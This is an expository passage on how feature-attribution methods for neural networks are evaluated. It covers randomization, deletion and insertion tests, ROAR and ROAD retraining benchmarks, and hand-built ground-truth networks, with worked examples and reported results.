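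Failing a randomization test matters most when the correct explanation should have changed. If an image contains several objects and a network has learned to use only one of them, its map should differ from a random network's. A map that stays the same when the layers that choose between classes are randomized can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Researchers have found this failure with guided backpropagation in some ImageNet classifiers. This rules out using the method to explain class choices in those classifiers, but doesn't rule it out for every network or every use.

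Passing a randomization test shows only that an attribution method is sensitive to the model's parameters. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), for example, found that randomizing a vision transformer destroyed the maps its method produced, and concluded that the method is sensitive in this way. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

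A deliberately bad method can pass the test. Suppose we reverse the gradient map's ranking, so that the pixels with the smallest slopes come first. The reversed map depends on the weights exactly as much as the original. Reversing two rankings leaves the correlation between them unchanged, so on the vision transformer in *Playing the network backward*, the reversed map would get the same nearly perfect result as the gradient map, −0.003, even though it highlights the pixels to which the output is least sensitive.

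## What happens to the output when the highest-ranked features are removed?

If an attribution correctly identifies the features the output depends on, removing those features should change the output more than removing others. A gradient map with its ranking reversed passes the randomization test as easily as the original, but it should fail a removal test because deleting its highest-ranked pixels would barely change the output.

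For one input, the test works like this:

1. Compute the attribution and rank the features from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top few percent with a fill value, such as the average colour.
3. Run the same model on the altered input and record its output for the original class.
4. Remove the next few percent and continue.
5. Repeat everything with the features in random order, for comparison.

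In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) ran the test on 5,000 small photographs. They removed 5% of the pixels at a time, up to 45%, by setting each one to the average value of its colour channel.

### What each measure rewards

The deletion curve plots the output as the features disappear. A good ranking makes it drop quickly, so the area under it is small. The insertion curve starts from an input with everything removed and puts the highest-ranked features back first, so it should rise quickly. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same two ideas at a fixed cutoff, such as the top 20% of words:

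comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top features alone)

Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a small fall means that the top features are enough.

All four measures depend only on the ranking. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity also use the sizes of the scores. Both remove many random sets of features S and compare the fall in output with the sum of the removed features' scores φᵢ:

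faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ φᵢ, f(x) − f(x without S))

infidelity = average of (Σ φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x without S)])²

Scores that are all ten times too large still get a perfect correlation but a very poor infidelity score. Sarpong and Commey give a more general formula for infidelity that also covers small changes to the input. It multiplies each score by the distance its feature moves, so it suits scores that are slopes. IG scores already include that distance, so using them directly in this formula would count it twice.

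### When one feature can replace another

Let f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 0.9) and baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is larger than x₂, so the slopes are 1 and 0 and integrated gradients (IG) gives attributions of (1, 0).

| Removed | Output | Actual fall | Fall predicted by IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

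Keeping only x₁ preserves the full output, so IG gets the best possible sufficiency score, 0. But deleting x₁ lowers the output by only 0.1, because x₂ makes up for most of the loss. IG correctly attributes the output of 1 along its path, but its attributions are a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing x₁.

The order of removal barely changes the deletion curve. Removing x₁ first gives an area of 0.70, and removing x₂ first gives 0.75. IG's order is the better one, but the best and worst orders give similar results because a near-perfect substitute is available.

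No pair of scores can predict the effects of all three removals, because the scores would have to be 0.1 and 0 and also add up to 1. If each removal counts equally, the scores with the lowest infidelity are 0.4 and 0.3, whose predictions are off by 0.3 for every removal. Their infidelity is 0.09, compared with 0.27 for IG and 0.135 for the Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.45. But 0.4 and 0.3 add up to only 0.7, so a method that minimizes infidelity violates completeness here.

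### Choices that change the result

Whether a feature is actually removed depends on the value that replaces it. Filling with black leaves a black pixel unchanged, just as a black baseline gives that pixel a score of zero. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results for text depend on whether the test masks or replaces tokens (words or pieces of words), and that comparisons should use identical perturbations.

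The size of the removed patch favours some methods over others. On a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, each cell of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map covers 256 pixels, so the map can't meaningfully rank the pixels within a cell. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) therefore removed whole regions when testing coarse maps in *NObSP*. Removing scattered single pixels also leaves their neighbours, which carry much of the same information.

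A test can remove features cumulatively, or it can restore each one before removing the next. In the earlier example where either of two features is enough to maintain the output, removing each separately has no effect, but when they are removed cumulatively, the entire drop is attributed to whichever is removed second.

An insertion test adds evidence to a deletion test only if it starts from an input that lacks more than the chosen features. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which explains a dementia classifier, defines insertion as masking the selected tokens and then restoring them. If nothing else is masked, restoring them recovers the original input, so the rise in the model's output under insertion equals the fall under deletion by definition.

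The result can also depend on whether the test measures logits (the raw class scores) or probabilities. With two classes, cutting the gap between the logits from 10 to 5 lowers the probability of the higher-scoring class only from 0.99995 to 0.993. The choice also affects the attribution itself. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, computed IG for the same output token using its logit, probability and log-probability. The rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

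The same correct attribution can produce very different deletion curves, depending on whether features are ranked by signed or absolute score. Suppose a linear model's scores are 5, −4 and 1, for a total output of 2. Both rankings remove the 5 first, which lowers the output to −3. Ranking by absolute value then removes the −4, which raises the output to 1, while ranking by signed value removes the 1, which lowers it to −4.

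### Testing the sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, argued that the usual measures neglect signs. Their test takes the feature with the largest absolute score, w*, removes it, and counts a violation if

w* × (f(x) − f(x without that feature)) < 0

Removing a token with a positive attribution score should lower the model's confidence, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three kinds of removal: deleting the token, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask.

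On models that combine attention with older recurrent or convolutional networks, IG failed the test in 9.5% of cases, compared with 42.5% for random scores. On two transformers that answer questions about images, IG was only slightly better than random, failing in 41.9% of cases compared with 46.8%. Gradient times input was worse than random, at 50.1%. The best method, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients throughout the network, failed in 21.2% of cases.

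The task alone can't explain IG's poor result on the transformers, because IG had only 4% violations on one of the older models that answer questions about images. Liu and colleagues suspected that the transformers' depth was the cause, and violations did rise when they added layers to smaller text models.

A violation doesn't prove that IG has divided the output incorrectly. Consider this function at (1, 1) with a zero baseline:

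f(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁²x₂ − 5x₁x₂² + 2x₂

The output is 1, and the exact IG scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but removing x₁ raises the output from 1 to 2. The score for x₁ is its correct share of the change in output along the straight line from the baseline to the input, but it has the wrong sign for the effect of removal. The wrong sign is probably the more serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a word supported a diagnosis.

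### Inputs the model has never seen

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal tests because the output may fall just because the altered input is unusual. This is the off-distribution problem.

Comparing with random removal helps account for damage that any deletion would cause, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Removing the pixels that one map ranks highest may leave scattered gaps in the image, while using another map may leave a single hole. One pattern may disrupt the network's output more than the other for reasons unrelated to the evidence removed.

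Blurring avoids sharp borders but leaves colours and rough shapes in place, so some of the evidence may survive. Another option is to fill the gap with realistic content sampled from a generative model. Sarpong and Commey point out that someone then has to check the generative model too.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) used a simpler infill for text, replacing words with words from other examples and excluding any that give away the label. It kept the highest-ranked 20% of words, altered the rest, and measured how often the kept words preserved more of the prediction than 50 random selections of the same size.

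One example is a film review containing "gorgeous witty seductive movie", which the model rates positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. The explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting every other word gives a score of 0.72, which beats 92% of random selections. Replacing those words with sampled ones instead gives 0.61, which beats only 68%.

In tests of seven language models on four tasks, the gap between deletion and infill was sometimes much larger. When Llama-3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, explanations based on attention beat random selections 86.4% of the time under deletion but 42.6% under infill. For a gradient method on the same task, the figures were 83.7% and 83.4%. On long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher figure, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves very little natural text.

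Basu and Chakraborty also found that explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations under deletion. Fourteen of these involved the gradient method, which often gave the highest rank to function words at the start of a sentence. A few of the 18 were within about a point of 50%, so "worse than random" is too strong for those.

A developer can also mask random parts of the inputs during the original training, so that masked inputs resemble the model's training data. The test then examines the same model that people use, but this approach doesn't work for a model that someone else has already trained. Fine-tuning that model on altered inputs, as F-Fidelity does, changes it. Basu and Chakraborty object that testing the fine-tuned model shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle altered inputs, not whether it is faithful for the deployed model. The same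 concern applies to ROAR, which trains a new model after the features are removed.

### Small changes and stability

In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image instead of removing features, then measure how far accuracy falls. The plain gradient did best. The test's design largely guarantees this, because the gradient is the direction in which a small change of a given size alters the output fastest. The test measures sensitivity to small changes, so it can't replace a test of removal.

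Other tests use small changes to measure stability, meaning how much the attribution itself changes. Max-sensitivity is the largest such change within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A method that returns the same map for every input explains nothing, yet it has a perfect max-sensitivity of 0. It therefore has the insensitivity to minor changes that Nielsen and colleagues, in their earlier tutorial *Robust Explainability*, called a crucial property of every explanation method.

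An attribution may also be unstable because the network itself is unstable. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. An explanation that stayed the same while the predictions changed this much would be suspicious. They propose comparing attributions only for nearby inputs to which the network gives a similar score for the same class.

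That is a fairer test, but it still depends on what the scores should mean. IG's scores for max(x₁, x₂), like those for the minimum, flip between the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), although the output stays at 1. The flip reflects a real change in which feature sets the output, but it misleads someone interested in removal, because removing either feature alone barely changes the output at either point.

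### Results for language models

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested IG on long film reviews (IMDb), single sentences from reviews (SST2) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). They removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and measured how often the model's answer flipped. More flips are better when tokens are removed, and fewer are better when they are restored.

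| Model and data | Deletion, IG | Deletion, random | Insertion, IG | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IMDb | 0.169 | 0.177 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST2 | 0.282 | 0.287 | 0.217 | 0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.114 | 0.209 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDb | 0.173 | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B, SST2 | 0.301 | 0.290 | 0.207 | 0.265 |
| Mistral-7B, BoolQ | 0.281 | 0.234 | 0.131 | 0.223 |

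IG beats random scores in all six insertion tests but in only three of the six deletion tests. The max example shows the same pattern, and redundancy may be part of the reason. Reviewers usually state their verdict several times in a long review, so inserting a few well-chosen words can restore the model's answer even though deleting them doesn't change it.

Inaccurate computation may also have weakened IG's results in the table. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps for IG, while *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* needed about 500 for Llama and Mistral models.

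They also found a flaw in "soft" removal tests, which blank out tokens at random instead of deleting the top few. In the soft version of sufficiency, a token's score is its probability of being kept, so a method that gives higher scores keeps more of the text. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and IG kept 18, so random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 to 0.089.

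Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average over the m tokens equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. With α = ½, they become 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. After this correction, IG on the larger Llama-3.1-70B beat random scores on soft sufficiency (0.601 to 0.510) but lost to them on soft comprehensiveness (0.366 to 0.377). Higher is better on both measures.

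Nguyen obtained better deletion results for integrated gradients (IG) with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The router's choices change abruptly along IG's path, and the gradients don't capture these jumps. Even with 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. Yet IG's ranking of the features beat random rankings for 91% of the output tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion.

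The size of the gap correlated only weakly with success in either test (−0.26 and −0.22), so a ranking can be useful even when completeness fails.

The 91% figure should be treated with some caution. Markers that format the conversation received 36% of the total attribution, much of it on the marker that begins every input. If the test deleted that marker, the output might have collapsed for reasons unrelated to the question. The model's own earlier output received another 29%, and the question only 25%. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Researchers studying generated text therefore have to state which tokens could receive a score.

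IG may also be more reliable about the few tokens with high scores than about the rest. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared IG scores with the measured effects of editing tokens in Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper's tentative explanation is that most tokens score so low that noise determines their order.

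*DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the tokens that integrated gradients (IG) ranked highest caused large drops in accuracy on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech. The paper criticises IG for concentrating on a few explicit terms and overlooking the context. But if the classifier relies on those terms, an explanation that concentrates on them is faithful.

### Do the measures agree?

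In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with one another. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. Nielsen and colleagues later found that the deletion and insertion measures gave contradictory results on photographs.

The averages in Liu and colleagues suggest that agreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency depends on the model. On the older attention models, the two measures ranked five methods in exactly the same order, with IG first. On the transformers, IG ranked third of nine methods on sufficiency but seventh on comprehensiveness. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because features can be enough to produce an output without being necessary for it.

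Other disagreements come from leaving out the random comparison. Basu and Chakraborty ran 120 tests in which they removed steps from a model's written reasoning. In 44% of them, raw comprehensiveness and the comparison with random removal led to different verdicts. In nearly all of those cases, the raw score looked good even though removing random steps did similar damage.

### What a study should report

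Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study using attributions should state:

1. the model and the exact output it explains, such as a logit or a probability
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping, clipping or use of absolute values
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling scheme, including the number of steps
6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't
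7. the approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
8. the result of at least one randomization test
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that might apply

They offer this as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers the attribution well but is too brief about the removal test. Their worked example for an image classifier gives an insertion area of 0.74 but not the starting image or the area for a random order, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. A study should also report the fill value, the patch size, the order of removal, whether the ranking used signed scores, and the result for random removal.

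## Does retraining the model after removal make the test fairer?

A removal test on a fixed model has the off-distribution problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured its size in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where it classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

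### How ROAR works

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked t% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new model with the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
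5. Repeat for several values of t, and compare the results with random removal.

The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores. The new model has learned not to rely on the fill colour, so the colour itself shouldn't lower its accuracy.

They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, where they knew which features carried the label:

x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10

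The label is whether z is positive. The list a is nonzero only for the first four features, so only those four contain z. The noise η reaches all 16 features through the list d, and ε is a little extra noise. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that don't contain z. A fixed linear model lost accuracy quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

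### Worse than random

The main experiment covered 18 attribution methods and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (dishes). Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each combination. The table gives the average accuracy in percent after 90% removal. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
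|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient map | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| IG | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient map and IG did worse than random at every level of removal on all three data sets. Guided backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10% removal, but clearly worse at 90%. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. On Birdsnap, a network trained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as high as with clean photographs.

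SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad differ from SmoothGrad only in how they combine a pixel's scores across the noisy copies of the image, 15 in this case. SmoothGrad averages the scores, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel scores 3 in one copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and the other two give it 9. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread widely over the image. They left explaining the huge difference in test results to future work.

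Other studies found similar results for IG. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) found that IG did poorly on Birdsnap and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021), accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't drop until 70% of the pixels, chosen using IG, had been removed.

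### The new model is a different model

Sarpong and Commey still regard ROAR as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because it controls for the shift in the data. But ROAR measures the accuracy of the retrained model, while the attribution explains the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) raises this objection and argues that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set.

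If a classifier recognises boats by the water under them, a faithful map highlights the water, so ROAR removes it. The new network learns to recognise hulls instead and remains accurate, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained model differs from the original but defended the test. They argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the model had no use for those pixels or other pixels carry the same information. They tested several levels of removal because they expected accuracy in the second case to drop suddenly once the last copy of the information was gone.

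This defence doesn't show that the boat classifier's attribution map is faithful. A later drop in accuracy would show that the photographs contained redundant information, but not which copy of it the original network had used.

Their artificial data has the same problem. The 12 features without z still contain the noise η, and a least-squares model can use them to cancel that noise in the other four. For a smaller example, let s be the signal, n the noise, and

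x₁ = s + n, x₂ = 2s + n, x₃ = n

The model x₁ − x₃ returns s exactly. Setting x₃ to 0 changes its output to s + n, so this model uses x₃, although x₃ by itself contains no signal. A retrained model can use x₂ − x₁ instead and still return s exactly. The fixed model's loss of accuracy in the original check was therefore the correct result, at least if the question is what that model used. ROAR correctly showed that a model could predict just as well without the 12 features.

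Hooker and colleagues make an exception for models that ignore some of their inputs by design, such as a rule that uses only one of two equivalent features. For these models, they recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining, or recomputing the attributions after each round. They thought deep networks didn't need this, but as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, nothing guarantees that a deep network uses every informative feature in proportion to its value.

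As a compromise, Cai and colleagues propose keeping the original network's hidden layers and retraining only the final layer, which produces the class scores. The network can then adapt to the altered images but can't learn entirely new features. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is also about 100 times faster. The method seems to fit the question better, although the final layer can still give weight to hidden features that the original network barely used.

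### Masks that give away the class

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network, unlike a fixed one, can learn to predict the label from the pattern of removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method finds the object, and ROAR covers it with a flat colour. The new network can then predict the label from the position of the flat patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good method a poor score.

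To see how much this matters in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, black-and-white pictures showing which pixels had been selected. With masks from IG combined with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They describe the leak in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image:

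I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side of the equation largely determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add when the mask is already known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself, and the third is the information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. A flat fill colour makes the mask plainly visible in the image, so the third term is zero and all of the second contributes to accuracy.

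To fix this, they make the removed pixels hard to spot. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, this gives a system of equations that a computer can solve quickly.

The altered images then look enough like ordinary ones that retraining hardly affects the ranking of methods. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when removal started with the most important pixels and 0.94 when it started with the least important. With the flat colour, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with about 65 minutes with ROAR.

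The two orders of removal also agreed better with the new fill. The correlation between their rankings rose from about zero with the flat colour to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. But this improvement didn't fully carry over to Food-101, where the correlation without retraining fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were very close on that data set, so small differences could change the ranking. Still, ROAD is the version without retraining, and its two orders didn't agree on these larger photographs.

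ROAD also reversed part of ROAR's ranking. On CIFAR-10, IG with ordinary SmoothGrad ranked above plain IG, and both ranked above the squared and variance versions that had done so well under ROAR. This comparison only ranks the methods against one another, so it doesn't show whether IG beats random removal.

Another way to stop the leak is to train a single substitute model on images with randomly masked pixels and use it to evaluate every attribution method. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this approach as EVAL-X, in which each pixel is masked with a probability of 50%. Random masks carry no information about the class, so the substitute can't learn to predict the class from them. However, it is still a different model from the one being explained.

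### Compact masks get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that depends on the shape of the mask. They compared two ways of removing pixels at random from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs: removing single pixels, and removing one rectangle of the same total area. Neither method uses the model or the content of the photograph.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
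|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, random block | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

At 90% removal, the shape of the removed region alone changes accuracy by almost 57 points. Removing scattered pixels leaves a sparse view of the whole bird, which the network can fill in from neighbouring pixels, while removing a block can hide the bird completely. Hooker and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy very likely means the original model used the removed pixels. The block is a counterexample, because its placement doesn't depend on any model.

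If compact masks get better scores, blurring an attribution map should improve its score. Khakzar and colleagues had suspected that grainy maps leave parts of an object visible to the new network, while smooth ones cover it. Zhang and colleagues had smoothed their own method's maps and obtained a better ROAR result. Song and colleagues tested the effect of blurring on three data sets, with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of the 81 ROAR comparisons and 78 of the 81 ROAD comparisons. Replacing each attribution value with the highest one in its immediate neighbourhood had nearly the same effect, improving the score in 74 ROAR and 76 ROAD comparisons. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth.

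Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add any information about the model. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source.

Song and colleagues also constructed a case where the processing destroys all the information about the model and the score still improves. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips, and let the label be x₁. Half the time the model relies on x₁ and the map is (2, 1), and half the time it relies on x₂ and the map is (1, 2). Removing the higher-scoring feature deletes the label in half the cases, so a retrained model can reach at most 75% accuracy. The processing replaces both scores with their sum, 3, and subtracts a tiny amount from the second. The map is now the same whichever feature the model relies on, and x₁ always ranks first. ROAR therefore always deletes the label,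 accuracy falls to 50%, and the useless map gets the better score. When the model relies on x₂, ROAR scores the faithful map poorly because removing x₂ leaves the label intact.

The blurring experiment is weaker evidence than this example or the random blocks, because blurring could make a map a better guide to which region matters without adding information. Similarly, the average of ten thermometer readings is a better estimate of the temperature than any one reading, though averaging adds no information. The better score after blurring may therefore be deserved, but it still shows that a score can improve without new information about the model.

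Song and colleagues found that smoothness predicted most of the differences between methods. They measured the total variation of each mask, which adds up the changes between neighbouring pixels and is low for smooth masks. Across the unblurred maps, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the data set and the level of removal. They recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores. A random block of the same area would be a useful control, since random single pixels are far too easy a comparison for a compact map. Their evidence comes from images, and the bias may differ in text, where information is less spread out between neighbours.

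### What remains of the verdict on IG

The preference for compact masks probably explains much of the gap between IG (68.20% on ImageNet) and VarGrad (10.41%), because IG's masks are scattered while VarGrad removes whole objects. But that preference can't easily explain why IG did worse than random removal, since random pixels are just as scattered.

The sign of the scores is a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues ranked IG's scores from most positive to most negative, so removing the top 90% left mostly pixels with large negative scores, which IG marks as strong evidence against the class. Many of these pixels lie on the object. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the negative pixels of a handwritten 7 trace a 1.

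A feature that several dog breeds share can count against the breed in the photograph. Suppose a patch of fur raises the raw score for breed A by 1 and for breed B by 2. In a photograph of breed A, the fur can lower the probability of A, giving it a negative attribution. ROAR then leaves the fur in photographs of A but removes it from photographs of B, where its attribution is positive. In the altered data, the fur appears only with breed A, and the new network can learn to use it to recognise A. Cai and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such shared features become more informative after the removal.

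Hooker and colleagues report supplementary results that fit this explanation. They also ran the opposite test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. On ImageNet, networks reached 70.38% accuracy when trained on IG's top 10% of pixels, 68.20% on its bottom 10%, and about 63.6% on a random 10%. Both ends of IG's ranking were therefore more informative than random pixels. When they squared IG's scores, so that the ranking ignored signs, IG did slightly better than random under ROAR.

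They dismissed the keeping test because it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues disagree, and obtained these results with IG when only 10% of the pixels remained:

| Data | Random 10% | IG's lowest 10% (ROAR) | IG's highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 (photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

IG also beat the gradient map and SmoothGrad in the keeping test on all three data sets. Cai and colleagues take this as confirmation that the test works, because they have theoretical reasons to expect IG to win. This reasoning is circular if the test is then used to show that IG is good. They also filled the removed pixels with IG's own baseline, which favors IG.

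The MNIST result is especially weak evidence. With a black baseline, IG gives nonzero scores only to the ink, which covers about a fifth of the image. The 10% of pixels it scores highest are therefore nearly all ink, whereas a random 10% includes a tenth of the ink. Ranking the pixels by brightness would have the same advantage without using the model. The positions of the kept pixels can also reveal the class. As Rong and colleagues point out, a map that selected the top of the image for one class and the bottom for another would get a perfect score.

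IG's signed ranking did worse than random under ROAR, but that doesn't show that IG is worse than random at finding what a network uses. The keeping tests don't show that it is good at this either. DiffROAR, a variant used by Shah and colleagues, at least avoids the random baseline by comparing the highest- and lowest-ranked parts of the same map. By that comparison, IG's highest 10% beat its lowest 10% in all three of Hooker and colleagues' data sets, but only by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

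The result also depends on the network. Cai and colleagues retrained only the final layers of two ImageNet classifiers after removing 40% of the pixels. On ResNet-50, accuracy was 51.9% when they kept the pixels with IG's highest scores, 25.7% when they removed those with the largest scores of either sign, and 43.3% when they removed pixels at random. On Swin-T, a vision transformer, the corresponding figures were 57.4%, 54.9% and 51.6%. Removing the pixels that IG scored as most relevant reduced the transformer's accuracy less than random removal did, even though ranking pixels by the size of their scores avoids the sign problem. Adding noise to the points along IG's path lowered the 54.9% to 38.5%, so Cai and colleagues suspect that the straight-line path causes the problem, either because the gradients are flat along much of it or because interacting features cancel out.

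## Do attributions find the features a model is known to use?

In removal tests, researchers infer what a model uses from how it behaves when they remove inputs. A more direct test is to take a model whose important features are already known and check whether the attribution finds them. Researchers can get such a model by setting its weights by hand, cutting connections so that some inputs can't affect an output, or building training data in which only one feature predicts the label, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their pairs of photographs.

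Networks with hand-set weights are usually small and may not behave like trained ones. Cutting connections shows which inputs cannot influence the output, but not which of the remaining inputs matter. The most serious weakness is in designed data, where the trained network may use something other than what the designer intended.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, showed that a network can classify images correctly without using every object that identifies the class. They trained a network on two images, one per class. Each image had one object in the centre and another at the edge, and either was enough to identify the class. The network classified both images correctly, even when given only the edge objects, but its accuracy fell to chance (50%) when given only the central ones. A faithful attribution map would therefore not highlight the central objects, yet a benchmark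 that counted both objects as correct would penalise it. Two training images is an extreme case, but high accuracy can't rule out the same problem in a larger data set.

Researchers should check what the network learned before they evaluate the attribution. Sarpong and Commey consider this check especially useful for text, where many shortcuts are single words or stock phrases that a researcher can plant.

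### Weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by programming a network themselves. Its task is to say which colour covers the most pixels in an image. Each image has four patches, each with its own colour, on a dark grey background with the RGB value (20, 20, 20). Using only ReLUs, they built a unit I_N that outputs 1 for the whole number N and 0 for any other. Three such units detect a colour with the value (R, G, B) in a pixel (r, g, b):

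C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The result is 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matches for each colour and turn the counts into probabilities. A pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, and a pixel of another patch colour lowers it. The correct scores are therefore 1 and −1, with 0 for the background. Extra channels imitate a trained network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs by disrupting the count when they detect a colour the network wasn't built for.

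Let aⱼ be the attribution of pixel j, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and gⱼ its correct score. The test measures

precision = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |aⱼ|

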